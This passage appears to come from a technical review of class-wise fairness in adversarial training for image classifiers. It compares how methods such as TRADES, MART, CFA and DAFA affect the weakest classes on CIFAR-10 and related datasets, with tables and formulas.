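Adversarial training costs cats 23.5 points of clean accuracy and gains them 17.3 points of robust accuracy. Automobiles lose 4.3 points and gain 65.7.

The gap appears on other datasets too. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst classes on six datasets (STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes):

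| | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 | 6.00 |
| SVHN | 5.47 | 37.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.80 | 52.80 |
| STL-10 | 36.13 | 51.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.00 | 44.00 |
| ImageNet | 68.00 | 78.00 |

The table's two columns differ in both the training and the test, so they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Xu and colleagues' clean accuracies do, and the gap among their four classes grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points with adversarial training. On ImageNet, most of the gap was there without adversarial training.

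The same classes tend to be weak across networks. Benz and colleagues compared how far each class lay above or below the average in different architectures trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and found cosine similarities above 0.93, where 1 means an identical pattern. Changing the optimizer, weight decay or learning-rate schedule made even less difference. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and found that cat was the weakest class in 13 and dog in the other four.

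Benz and colleagues suggest that a class is weak when another class looks much like it. Tian and colleagues found errors that fit this explanation. When they attacked a TRADES model's 1,000 cat test images, it labelled 262 as cats, 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs and 113 as deer. They also removed all the dogs from the training set and retrained a smaller network. Of 200 cat images that had previously been misclassified as dogs under attack, 119 became robust, so most were not misclassified as another class instead.

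Image backgrounds, as well as similarity between classes, can make a class less robust. Replacing the background of every cat test image with plain white raised the number that the TRADES model classified correctly under attack from 262 to 403. Clean accuracy on the same images rose by only 3.2 points.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is worst-class robust accuracy. Tian and colleagues also define the class-wise variance (CV) and the maximum class-wise discrepancy (MCD). If a_c is the accuracy on class c, ā the average and C the number of classes, then

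$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(a_c-\bar a)^2, \qquad \mathrm{MCD} = \max_c a_c - \min_c a_c$$

On CIFAR-10, the variance across classes was 10.75 for clean accuracy after ordinary training and 284.43 for robust accuracy after adversarial training, or standard deviations of 3.3 and 16.9 points. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also reports this variance, under AutoAttack, and again finds that cat and deer are the most vulnerable classes.

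Measures of spread across classes can rise even when the weakest class improves. In one comparison by Tian and colleagues, TRADES reached 29.4% robust accuracy on cats under PGD, against 25.3% for standard adversarial training. It gained even more on automobiles, so its variance and its best-to-worst gap were both larger. A network can also reduce the spread by getting worse on its easy classes.

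A similar problem affects a conclusion in *GF-Score*, because the absolute gap between a model's best and worst classes tends to grow with its average score. Shah and colleagues score each class by the average margin between the network's confidence in the correct class and in the strongest wrong one, counting misclassified images as zero. With a suitable scaling, this score is meant as a lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the prediction. Models with higher average scores had larger gaps between their best and worst classes, and Shah and colleagues took this as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness. For example, a wide network by Augustin and colleagues had an average of 0.526 and a gap of 0.319, compared with 0.117 and 0.200 for a model by Rice and colleagues. But the first network's worst class scored 0.335, more than ten times the 0.031 of the second. Its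 Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, was also much lower, at 0.105 against 0.309.

Xu and colleagues split the robust error of each class into two parts, as TRADES does for the whole dataset:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(k) = \underbrace{P\big(F(x)\ne y \mid y=k\big)}_{\text{standard error}} + \underbrace{P\big(F(x)=y,\; F(x')\ne y \text{ for some } x' \mid y=k\big)}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

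Here F(x) is the predicted class and x′ is any input within ε of x. Clean accuracy can't reveal the boundary error. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an example with three artificial classes. A classifier separates them about equally well, but one lies much closer to the decision boundary than the others.

For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found an average standard error of 15.5% and an average boundary error of 40.9%, which add up to the robust error of 56.4%. The worst-class values are 33.8% for standard error, 55.9% for boundary error and 82.7% for robust error, which don't add up because they come from different classes. The class with a standard error of 33.8% can have a boundary error of at most 48.9%, or its robust error would exceed 82.7%.

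The split also shows trade-offs within the weakest classes. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on the TRADES penalty from 1 to 6, the worst-class robust error fell from 84.7% to 77.6%, but the worst-class standard error rose from 31.2% to 39.1%.

### Friendly adversarial training and the weakest class

Wei and colleagues made a direct test of a per-example method on the weakest class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with PreActResNet-18 described above, friendly adversarial training, which stops each attack soon after it succeeds, cost one point of average AutoAttack accuracy. The worst-class results, with standard deviations over five runs, were:

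| Worst-class accuracy | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | Clean, last checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 ± 1.6 | 20.1 ± 1.3 | 65.1 ± 2.4 | 15.5 ± 1.8 |
| Friendly | 69.2 ± 0.8 | 17.2 ± 1.3 | 70.8 ± 1.9 | 14.8 ± 1.6 |
| Standard, weight averaging | 61.6 ± 0.5 | 21.3 ± 0.8 | 67.7 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.5 |
| Friendly, weight averaging | 66.7 ± 0.6 | 18.3 ± 0.5 | 71.2 ± 0.4 | 15.7 ± 0.7 |

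At the best checkpoint without weight averaging, friendly adversarial training raises worst-class clean accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and lowers worst-class robust accuracy by 2.9 points. In relative terms, robust accuracy falls by 14% for the weakest class and by about 2% on average.

If the same class is weakest on both measures, its boundary error rises from 43.8% to 52.0%. Most of that increase comes from images that the network now classifies correctly when they are clean but misclassifies under attack. The rest comes from images that it used to classify correctly under attack.

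Each method's results have a standard deviation of 1.3 points across runs, so if they are normally distributed, comparing a single run of each would give the opposite ranking about one time in eighteen. Over five runs, the mean difference of 2.9 points is about 3.5 times its standard error of 0.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With weight averaging, the difference is 3.0 points and the standard error only about 0.4. At the last checkpoint without weight averaging, the difference shrinks to 0.7 points, which is smaller than its standard error.

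Results on Tiny ImageNet are less clear. Its test set has only 50 images per class, so Wei and colleagues averaged over the worst fifth of the classes. They attacked at 4/255. At the best checkpoint, friendly adversarial training lowered AutoAttack accuracy on these classes from 3.6% to 2.6%. With weight averaging, accuracy was practically the same, at 4.1% against 4.2%.

### Why shorter attacks might hurt a hard class

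One explanation is that hard classes contain more hard examples. Friendly adversarial training shortens the attack only on images where PGD can fool the network. Tian and colleagues tested a standard wide network, and PGD fooled it on 74.7% of the cat test images and 28.4% of the automobiles. Training images are easier for the network, but the order of the classes is probably the same. Early stopping would then weaken the attack on most cats, while most automobiles would still get all ten steps. The contrast is greater for images that the network misclassifies without an attack, which receive no perturbation when τ = 0. These make up about 35% of cats and 6% of automobiles in the figures from Xu and colleagues.

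This account fits the rise in clean accuracy and the fall in robust accuracy, but it must be incomplete. Wei and colleagues' class-level method also weakens the attack on hard classes, by giving them a smaller ε, yet it raises worst-class robust accuracy. Weaker attacks on a hard class are therefore not harmful in themselves. The difference may be that early stopping produces images barely past the decision boundary, whereas a slightly smaller ε still lets the attack push many images well beyond it.

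The loss might also come mostly from a general drop in robustness rather than from how the method treats individual images. Many images in the weak classes lie close to the boundary, so any general drop should show up there first. Similarly, when Tian and colleagues strengthened the test attack on a standard model from one step to twenty, accuracy fell by 16.2 points on cats and 9.6 on automobiles.

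Two controls would separate these explanations. One would train with a smaller uniform ε, chosen to match the average robust accuracy of friendly adversarial training. The other would keep the same mix of attack lengths but assign them to images at random. If the cat class lost as much robustness under either control, the shorter attacks on hard examples would not be the reason.

### Do methods that emphasise hard examples help?

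MART, GAIRAT and MAIL give hard examples more weight, so by the same reasoning they should help the hard classes. MART seems to do so under PGD. Tian and colleagues trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with PGD-20, then with a version that multiplies the output scores by a constant, much as Hitaj and colleagues did with GAIRAT. They tried four constants and kept the most damaging one for each model:

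| | Average, PGD | Average, scaled PGD | Cat, PGD | Cat, scaled PGD | Deer, PGD | Deer, scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.1 | 51.8 | 25.3 | 25.2 | 36.7 | 33.9 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 54.6 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 40.6 | 35.6 |
| MART | 58.2 | 54.3 | 35.4 | 26.3 | 37.7 | 27.5 |

Under the scaled attack, MART's ten-point lead over standard training on cats shrinks to about one point, and its one-point lead on deer becomes a deficit of more than six. MART has the smallest gap between its best and worst classes of the three methods under ordinary PGD, at 42.6 points, but its gap under the scaled attack is 50.8 points, compared with 46.8 for standard training.

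The scaled attack causes most of its extra errors in the weak classes because the network spreads its probabilities most evenly there. Cat and deer images had the most even predictions in all the models Tian and colleagues examined, and when predictions are even, the gradient of cross-entropy is a poor guide for an attack. Measuring fairness with PGD alone is therefore even less reliable than measuring average robust accuracy with it.

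For GAIRAT, the split into standard and boundary error is informative. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) compares GAIRAT and friendly adversarial training with balance adversarial training (BAT), a method designed to even out the classes. The table shows by how many points each method's worst-class error on CIFAR-10 exceeds BAT's:

| | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
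|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1.9 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| GAIRAT | 9.0 | 2.5 | 9.0 |

GAIRAT's worst-class boundary error is 10.8 points lower than friendly adversarial training's, and its worst-class standard error is 7.1 points higher, as expected if GAIRAT emphasises hard examples and friendly adversarial training eases the attack on them. GAIRAT's worst-class robust error is 3.9 points lower. This comparison does not show whether GAIRAT also improves on standard training, and its average robust accuracy falls so far under AutoAttack that an advantage measured with PGD might disappear.

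Wang and colleagues, who proposed MAIL, warn that it raises fairness questions because it treats individuals unequally during training. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that MAIL and GAIRAT both beat unweighted methods on RA-Tail-30, a measure of robustness in the weak tail of the data. It also finds that methods with heuristic weights have lower average accuracy under AutoAttack than standard training. As with MART, the apparent help for weak examples comes with lower accuracy under stronger attacks.

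The most favourable result comes from hard adversarial example mining (HAM), which concentrates training on hard adversarial examples. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reports a worst-class robust error 18.8% lower than with standard adversarial training, with no loss of average robustness. Even if this reduction is relative rather than in percentage points, it is several times larger than the increase that friendly adversarial training causes.

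MMA training and IAAT resemble friendly adversarial training, since both use smaller perturbations on images near the decision boundary. Scores from Shah and colleagues allow a rough comparison for an MMA model trained for ℓ2 attacks. It scored 0.039 on cat, its weakest class, against an average of 0.086. The model by Rice and colleagues scored 0.031 on its weakest classes, cat and dog, with a higher average of 0.117. MMA therefore looks more even across classes, contrary to the prediction that it would harm the weak ones. But the two models differ in more than the training method, and the scores depend on a network's confidence as well as its robustness. For IAAT, harm to weak classes is only predicted from its update rule.

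Wei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "instance-wise adaptive approaches are not helpful for robustness fairness". They cite eight such methods, including IAAT, MMA, MART and GAIRAT, but tested only friendly adversarial training. They compare its worst-class accuracy of 17.2% with 21.7% for TRADES, but TRADES uses a different loss, so standard training, at 20.1%, is the fairer comparison. Their experiment shows that one method that weakens attacks on hard examples hurts the weakest class. They didn't test methods that emphasise hard examples, and HAM is a possible counterexample.

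### The choice of checkpoint

Worst-class accuracy also depends heavily on when training stops. Benz and colleagues saw class accuracies fluctuate strongly early in training and settle down later, when the learning rate was lower. In adversarial training, Wei and colleagues still found large swings in epochs 101 to 120, just after the first cut in the learning rate, which is when average robust accuracy peaks. Worst-class robust accuracy often changed by nearly ten points from one epoch to the next, while the average moved by less than one. Two checkpoints from the same run show the effect:

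| | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 108 | 53.2 | 23.5 |
| Epoch 110 | 52.6 | 28.1 |

The usual rule selects the epoch with the highest average, which is epoch 108 in this run. At epoch 110, the average is 0.6 points lower but the weakest class is 4.6 points higher. That 4.6-point gain is larger than the 2.9-point difference between standard and friendly adversarial training.

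Similarity between classes is a plausible reason for the swings. If an update moves the boundary between cats and dogs slightly towards the dogs, more cats become robust and about as many dogs stop being robust. This changes the accuracy of the weakest class but hardly affects the average.

The rule that Wei and colleagues used, which also counts worst-class accuracy, would rank epoch 110 higher. It applies equally to all methods, but picking the highest of many fluctuating values favours methods that fluctuate more. Weight averaging reduces this problem by smoothing differences between epochs. It lowered the standard deviation of worst-class AutoAttack accuracy from 1.3 to 0.8 points for standard training and from 1.3 to 0.5 for friendly adversarial training. Friendly adversarial training still trailed by three points, so a lucky choice of checkpoint does not explain the gap. Such luck could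 still explain the class results for MART, which come without repeated runs. Even MART's six-point deficit on deer is smaller than some of the changes Wei and colleagues saw between neighbouring epochs.

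## Setting perturbation size and loss by class

Another way to protect weak classes is to use one ε and one loss weight for all images of a class, based on how well the network performs on that class as a whole. The main methods of this kind all use special settings for hard classes, but some raise their ε above the usual 8/255 while others lower it.

### Limits on how far a class may fall behind

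Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning, which limits the gap between each class and the average. It uses their split of the robust error into standard error (mistakes on clean images) and boundary error (correct predictions that an attack can overturn). For every class k, the method requires

$$R_{\text{std}}(k) - \bar R_{\text{std}} \le \tau_1, \qquad R_{\text{bndy}}(k) - \bar R_{\text{bndy}} \le \tau_2$$

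where the bars mark the averages over all classes, and both limits are 5 or 7 percentage points. Standard adversarial training left one class 18.3 points above the average standard error, far beyond either limit.

Training starts from a network that is already robust. The algorithm measures the standard error and boundary error of each class on 300 held-out images per class. If a class exceeds the limit on either error, the algorithm raises the weight on the matching part of that class's loss in proportion to the excess, trains further and measures again. The loss uses cross-entropy on clean images as a proxy for the standard error and the TRADES penalty for changed predictions as a proxy for the boundary error.

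A second version responds to a high boundary error by enlarging the class's ε:

$$\varepsilon_k \leftarrow \varepsilon_k \cdot \exp\!\big(\alpha\,(R_{\text{bndy}}(k) - \bar R_{\text{bndy}} - \tau_2)\big)$$

The published formula omits the average, though the rest of the paper compares each class with it, so the formula as written would enlarge ε for every class with a boundary error above τ₂. With α = 1, chosen here for illustration, a class that is ten points over the limit goes from 8/255 to 8.8/255 in one update. No ε may exceed 16/255.

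Xu and colleagues added the second version because of a test on the deer class in CIFAR-10. They first multiplied the weight on the deer images' boundary error by up to 4.5 and left the other classes unchanged. The boundary error for deer fell, but the standard error rose. When they instead multiplied the ε for deer by up to 2.5, the boundary error and the robust error both fell, and the standard error did not rise. They conclude that changing the weight only trades one kind of error for the other within the class, while a larger ε makes the class more robust relative to the others.

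The full method also raises the weight on clean errors, so its results are less one-sided than the deer test. With limits of 5 points, PreActResNet-18 gave these results under PGD, converted from errors to accuracies except for the boundary error:

| | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Boundary error, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 66.2 | 55.9 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
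| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| Higher weights | 84.0 | 77.5 | 54.2 | 42.4 | 26.7 |
| Larger ε | 83.1 | 75.1 | 50.6 | 48.1 | 24.5 |
| Both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 44.5 | 47.3 | 30.5 |

Enlarging ε lowers the worst-class boundary error more than raising the weights does. But raising the weights alone gives higher worst-class robust accuracy, because it removes more clean errors. Doing both is 13.2 points better than standard training on the weakest class.

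Under AutoAttack, Wei and colleagues measured worst-class robust accuracy of 25.4% for Fair Robust Learning and 21.7% for TRADES, a lead of less than four points, compared with about eight under PGD. Fair Robust Learning had lower average robust accuracy, at 45.9% versus 48.3% for TRADES. When both methods used weight averaging, Fair Robust Learning was 1.4 points ahead of TRADES on the weakest class and 3.6 points behind on average.

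### Smaller perturbations for hard classes

Wei and colleagues suspected that a large ε was unsuitable for hard classes. They trained eight standard models on CIFAR-10 with uniform perturbation sizes from 2/255 to 16/255, then attacked each with PGD-10 at 8/255 and compared the classes at two stages of training.

In epochs 101 to 120, when average robust accuracy peaked, the easy classes became steadily more robust as the training ε grew, but bird, cat and deer became less robust once ε passed 8/255. In epochs 181 to 200, every class became more robust with a larger ε. Wei and colleagues attribute these late gains to reduced robust overfitting, and suggest that Fair Robust Learning helps hard classes for the same reason. They aimed instead to improve the weakest class at the best checkpoint.

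Their method, class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), sets ε from the share t_k of class k's training images that withstood the attack in the previous epoch:

$$\varepsilon_k = (\lambda_1 + t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

For standard adversarial training, λ₁ is 0.5. A hard class with t_k = 0.3 gets ε_k = 0.8 × 8/255 = 6.4/255, and an easy class with t_k = 0.7 gets ε_k = 1.2 × 8/255 = 9.6/255. The rule partly corrects itself, because a smaller ε_k weakens the training attack, which raises t_k and then ε_k. In practice, the bird, cat, deer and dog classes trained with ε_k below 8/255, and the other classes trained with ε_k above it.

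The sum λ₁ + t_k also changes the average ε, so a better uniform ε might explain part of the benefit. For example, if robust overfitting raises t_k to 0.9 for some class late in training, that class's ε grows to 11.2/255. Two results count against this as the main explanation. Values of λ₁ from 0.3 to 0.7, which shift the formula's result by up to 3.2/255 for every class, all improved on standard training in both average and worst-class robust accuracy. In the uniform sweep, training with ε above 8/255 hardly improved the peak.

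For TRADES, CFA also adjusts the weight on the penalty:

$$\beta_k = (\lambda_2 + t_k)\,\beta, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{\text{clean loss} + \beta_k \cdot \text{penalty}}{1 + \beta_k}$$

With β = 6 and λ₂ = 0.5, the hard class in the example gets β_k = 4.8 and the easy one 7.2. The clean loss then has a weight of 1/(1 + β_k), which is 0.17 for the hard class and 0.12 for the easy one. Another sweep motivated this rule. Raising β for all classes made easy classes more robust with little loss of clean accuracy, while hard classes lost much clean accuracy and gained little robustness. But in a plotted run with λ₂ = 0.4, β_k stayed near the original 6 for hard classes and went above it for easy ones, so the rule mostly strengthened the penalty for easy classes.

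The third part of CFA is a filter on weight averaging. After each epoch, the algorithm measures robust accuracy on held-out images and adds the new weights to the running average only if accuracy on the weakest class is at least 20%. The held-out set has only 100 images per class, so an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of four percentage points, and the filter will sometimes admit or reject a checkpoint by chance.

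Wei and colleagues tested the parts separately with AutoAttack on PreActResNet-18:

| | Standard, average | Standard, worst class | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.7 | 20.1 | 48.3 | 21.7 |
| Class-level ε | 47.6 | 22.8 | 48.4 | 22.5 |
| Class-level β | | | 48.9 | 23.5 |
| Class-level ε and β | | | 49.2 | 23.8 |
| Ordinary weight averaging | 49.6 | 21.3 | 49.7 | 24.2 |
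| Filtered weight averaging | 49.3 | 23.1 | 49.4 | 25.1 |
| Full CFA | 50.1 | 24.4 | 50.1 | 26.5 |

Class-level ε alone raises the average accuracy of standard training by 0.9 points and its worst-class accuracy by 2.7. It helps TRADES much less. When standard training already uses filtered averaging, class-level ε adds 0.8 points to average accuracy and 1.3 to worst-class accuracy, so the gains from the two partly overlap. Class-level ε raises worst-class accuracy by 1.7 points for friendly adversarial training, whose weakest class does especially badly.

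Compared with ordinary weight averaging, full CFA gains half a point of average robust accuracy and 3.1 points on the weakest class in standard training, and loses 1.1 points of average clean accuracy. CFA improved results over TRADES on the bird, cat, deer and frog classes and slightly lowered them on horse and ship.

CFA also loses less robustness late in training. Between the best and last checkpoints, average robust accuracy falls from 49.6% to 44.3% with ordinary averaging and from 50.1% to 47.7% with CFA. The filter may be one reason. When a network overfits, its accuracy on the weakest class tends to drop below the threshold, and the filter then keeps the network's later weights out of the average.

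### Larger perturbations for hard classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that a class is hard mainly because other classes resemble it. When they trained a network on cats and four other CIFAR-10 animals, cat was the least robust class. When they trained another network on the same cat images with planes, ships, trucks and cars, cat was the most robust. Across all ten classes, robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others in the network's internal features. It showed no clear relation to how widely a class's images were spread.

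If dogs are the reason that cats do badly, weakening the training on trucks should do little for cats. The method, distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), therefore moves weight to a hard class mostly from its easier neighbours. It measures similarity by p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives class j on attacked images of class i. For each pair in which i is the harder class, meaning p_i(i) < p_j(j), the algorithm makes the transfer

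$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j), \qquad W_j \leftarrow W_j - \lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j)$$

Every weight starts at 1, and λ is 1 on CIFAR-10. Take three classes with invented probabilities:

| Images of | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Probability of truck | Weight W | ε in units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 10.5 |
| Dog | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 6.2 |
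| Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 7.3 |

The dog class transfers a weight of 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27 to the cat class. The truck class transfers 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 to each of the cat and dog classes. The dog class ends up with the lowest weight, although it is harder than the truck class, because it is so close to the cat class. The transfers keep the average weight at 1, so the method, unlike CFA, does not change the average ε.

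The weight enters the TRADES loss in two places:

$$W_y\, L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le W_y \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The algorithm computes the weights once, after 70 of 110 epochs, from probabilities that training produces anyway, so it adds almost no computation.

Lee and colleagues leave the penalty's weight unchanged, citing Wei and colleagues' finding that a large β hurts the clean accuracy of hard classes. CFA and DAFA therefore set the loss in broadly similar ways, since both give hard classes more weight on clean images relative to the penalty.

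Lee and colleagues tested ResNet-18 with adaptive auto attack (A³), a strong attack that chooses its starting points adaptively. They averaged the results of the last five epochs in each of three runs:

| | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class | Standard, average | Standard, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.80 | 21.31 | 48.65 | 18.27 |
| Class-level loss weight | 49.41 | 28.10 | 48.53 | 25.45 |
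| Class-level ε | 49.51 | 23.64 | 48.94 | 15.24 |
| Both | 49.05 | 30.53 | 48.02 | 21.83 |

The loss weight accounts for most of the improvement. It adds about seven points to the weakest class in both kinds of training and lowers the average by less than half a point. Enlarging ε for hard classes adds 2.3 points in TRADES but subtracts three in standard training, where combining the two changes does worse than using the loss weight alone.

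Changing β uniformly cannot produce a similar gain. With ordinary TRADES, worst-class accuracy was 16.0% at β = 1, 21.1% at 3, 21.3% at 6 and 20.9% at 9. DAFA raised it by 4.6 to 9.2 points across these four values.

The role of similarity is less certain. Lee and colleagues got almost the same results when they measured similarity from internal features instead of probabilities. But these tests don't include a version of DAFA that moves the same amount of weight to hard classes and takes it equally from all the others, so they don't show how much it helps to take the weight from similar classes.

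### Two toy models that answer different questions

Both groups support their rules with theorems about two classes. Wei and colleagues use a data model in which one feature, x₁, is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the label y with probability p_y. The attack cannot change this feature. The other d features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, so an attack can easily reverse them. The class y = −1 is hard because x₁ disagrees with the label more often in that class (p₋₁ < p₊₁).

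The classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + (x₂ + … + x_{d+1})/w. A larger w means that it relies more on x₁. Training at perturbation size ε makes the best value

$$w^* = \frac{1}{2(\eta-\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{p}{2-p}, \qquad p = p_{+1} + p_{-1}$$

which grows with ε as long as ε < η. For a test attack of size 2η, the robust accuracy of class y is

$$R_y = p_y\, \Phi\!\Big(\frac{w - d\eta}{\sqrt d}\Big) + (1-p_y)\, \Phi\!\Big(\frac{-w - d\eta}{\sqrt d}\Big)$$

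where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Clean accuracy has the same form with the signs of η reversed. Setting d = 1, η = 0.4, p₊₁ = 0.85 and p₋₁ = 0.70 gives:

| | Training at ε = 0 | Training at ε = 0.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy class, clean | 84.7 | 85.0 | +0.3 |
| Hard class, clean | 72.0 | 70.1 | −1.9 |
| Easy class, robust | 74.7 | 84.7 | +10.0 |
| Hard class, robust | 62.0 | 69.8 | +7.8 |

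The stronger training attack lowers the hard class's clean accuracy but raises its robust accuracy by almost eight points. Wei and colleagues' last theorem gives the general result that robust accuracy rises for both classes as w grows, but less for the hard one. The theorem therefore supports their claim that strong attacks harm hard classes, but only for clean accuracy. It does not predict the loss of robustness that they measured for bird, cat and deer at the best checkpoints, and it agrees better with the gains at the end of training.

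The model also uses one ε for both classes. Using a different ε for each class might shift the boundary in favour of one class, but the model's classifier has no constant term, so its boundary cannot shift this way.

Lee and colleagues study that shift in an appendix, using two normally distributed classes with the same spread and centres at equal distances from zero. Training attacks move each centre towards the other class, and the best boundary lies halfway between the moved centres. Suppose the centres are at 2 and −2 on a line, with a standard deviation of 1. If training uses ε = 1 for the positive class and 0.5 for the negative class, the centres move to 1 and −1.5, and the best boundary moves from 0 to −0.25.

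Under a test attack of 0.75, the positive class then has 93.3% robust accuracy instead of 89.4%, and the negative class has 84.1% instead of 89.4%. A larger ε helps the class that gets it, at the other's expense, and here the average falls slightly. (The published theorem describes the effect the wrong way round in words, but its equation and proof agree with this example.)

In this model neither class is hard to begin with. Lee and colleagues' main theorems include a hard class and show that its error falls as the two classes move apart, but they use the same ε for both classes. The hard class in these theorems is hard because it has a wider spread, although the CIFAR-10 measurements showed no clear link between spread and accuracy. Neither group has proved that its rule for ε is best for a hard class.

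### Which direction is right for ε?

The experiments on uniform ε are also inconclusive, because Wei and colleagues raised ε to 12/255 for both cats and dogs. The cat class may have lost robustness because its own ε was too large, or because the larger ε helped neighbouring classes more. In the deer test, by contrast, Xu and colleagues changed only one class.

Tests of class-level ε without any other change come closer to an answer. The table gives worst-class robust accuracy before and after, under AutoAttack for CFA and A³ for DAFA:

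| | Standard training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller ε for hard classes (CFA) | 20.1 → 22.8 | 21.7 → 22.5 |
| Larger ε for hard classes (DAFA) | 18.3 → 15.2 | 21.3 → 23.6 |

In standard training, both groups' results favour a smaller ε for hard classes. In TRADES, each rule helps, but a larger ε for hard classes helps more. CFA's gain of 0.8 points in TRADES is not much more than the standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs.

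Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss on clean images. TRADES trains on both clean and attacked images, so a large ε for cats can extend the region classified as cat while keeping clean cats inside it. Standard adversarial training uses only attacked images. With ten classes, the attack can push cats towards several others, and the network may assign even clean cats to one of them. The clean accuracies fit this explanation. In standard training, the larger ε lowered worst-class clean accuracy from 64.6% to 54.9%, while in TRADES on the similar PreActResNet-18 it stayed near 66.5%.

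Two further tests support the explanation. When the network only had to distinguish birds from cats, the class with the larger ε did better even in standard training, as expected if other classes cause the harm. Lee and colleagues also trained a ten-class network on random points between each clean image and its attacked version. Using a larger ε for hard classes then raised worst-class robust accuracy by about two points, to 16.4%. This is still below the 18.3% from ordinary standard training, so the test doesn't offer a better method.

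Wei and colleagues' explanation is that a larger ε only reduces robust overfitting. This fits DAFA less well, because Lee and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105 and stopped at epoch 110. That leaves little time for overfitting, yet the larger ε still helped in TRADES. The explanation may fit Fair Robust Learning better, which continues to train a finished network for many epochs.

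The choice of ε therefore seems to depend on whether the loss includes clean images. A direct test would train TRADES and standard models with both rules, using the same schedule and average ε. It would also need to test CFA's reduction in ε for hard classes separately from its increase for easy ones, since either could explain the gain.

### What the weakest class gains and the average loses

Lee and colleagues also retrained the competing methods with their original code, including balance adversarial training and worst-class adversarial training. Worst-class adversarial training, proposed by Li and Liu in 2023, measures each class on held-out images and updates the class's loss weight accordingly. All the methods below build on TRADES, and the robust accuracies are under A³:

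| | CIFAR-10, clean average | CIFAR-10, robust average | CIFAR-10, robust worst class | CIFAR-100, robust average | CIFAR-100, robust worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.04 | 49.80 | 21.31 | 25.60 | 1.33 |
| Fair Robust Learning | 82.97 | 44.68 | 25.84 | 24.93 | 1.80 |
| CFA | 79.81 | 50.78 | 27.62 | 23.49 | 1.67 |
| Balance | 87.16 | 45.89 | 17.82 | 23.42 | 0.20 |
| Worst-class | 80.97 | 46.30 | 28.55 | 22.65 | 1.87 |
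| DAFA | 81.63 | 49.05 | 30.53 | 25.08 | 2.33 |

On CIFAR-10, DAFA gains 9.2 points on the weakest class but loses 0.75 points of average robust accuracy. Worst-class adversarial training gains 7.2 points on the weakest class but loses 3.5 on average. Fair Robust Learning loses more on average than it gains on the weakest class.

In the table, balance adversarial training is the only method that makes the weakest class less robust than TRADES does. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* reports the opposite under PGD-20, with 29.7% worst-class accuracy against 26.2% for TRADES. The method trains on the last point of each attack that the network classifies correctly and the first point it misclassifies. Its stated aim is to adjust the attack for each class, but the algorithm stops the attack separately for each image, much like friendly adversarial training. This per-image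 stopping fits the method's high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy in the table.

The other part of the method is a penalty that pulls the predictions at both points towards equal probabilities for all classes. In the original ablation, this penalty raised worst-class accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.1% to 29.7%. However, the results for MART suggested that cross-entropy is a poor guide for an attack when the predicted probabilities are nearly equal, so the penalty may have weakened PGD more than it strengthened the network.

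The comparison between CFA and DAFA needs more care, because CFA includes weight averaging and the other rows do not. Lee and colleagues therefore ran both on CFA's 200-epoch schedule and averaged five checkpoints from after the second cut in the learning rate:

| CIFAR-10, TRADES loss | Clean average | Robust average | Robust worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight averaging | 83.97 | 50.62 | 22.16 |
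| CFA's ε and β, ordinary averaging | 81.68 | 51.01 | 23.16 |
| Full CFA, filtered averaging | 79.81 | 50.78 | 27.62 |
| DAFA, ordinary averaging | 83.19 | 50.63 | 29.95 |
| DAFA, filtered averaging | 82.93 | 50.06 | 30.48 |

CFA's class-level settings add only one point to the weakest class with ordinary averaging, and the filter adds another 4.5. Full CFA loses 4.2 points of clean accuracy compared with TRADES. DAFA adds 7.8 points to the weakest class and loses 0.8 points of clean accuracy, with no loss of average robust accuracy. A competing group measured these results at late checkpoints, but the gap between the two methods is large.

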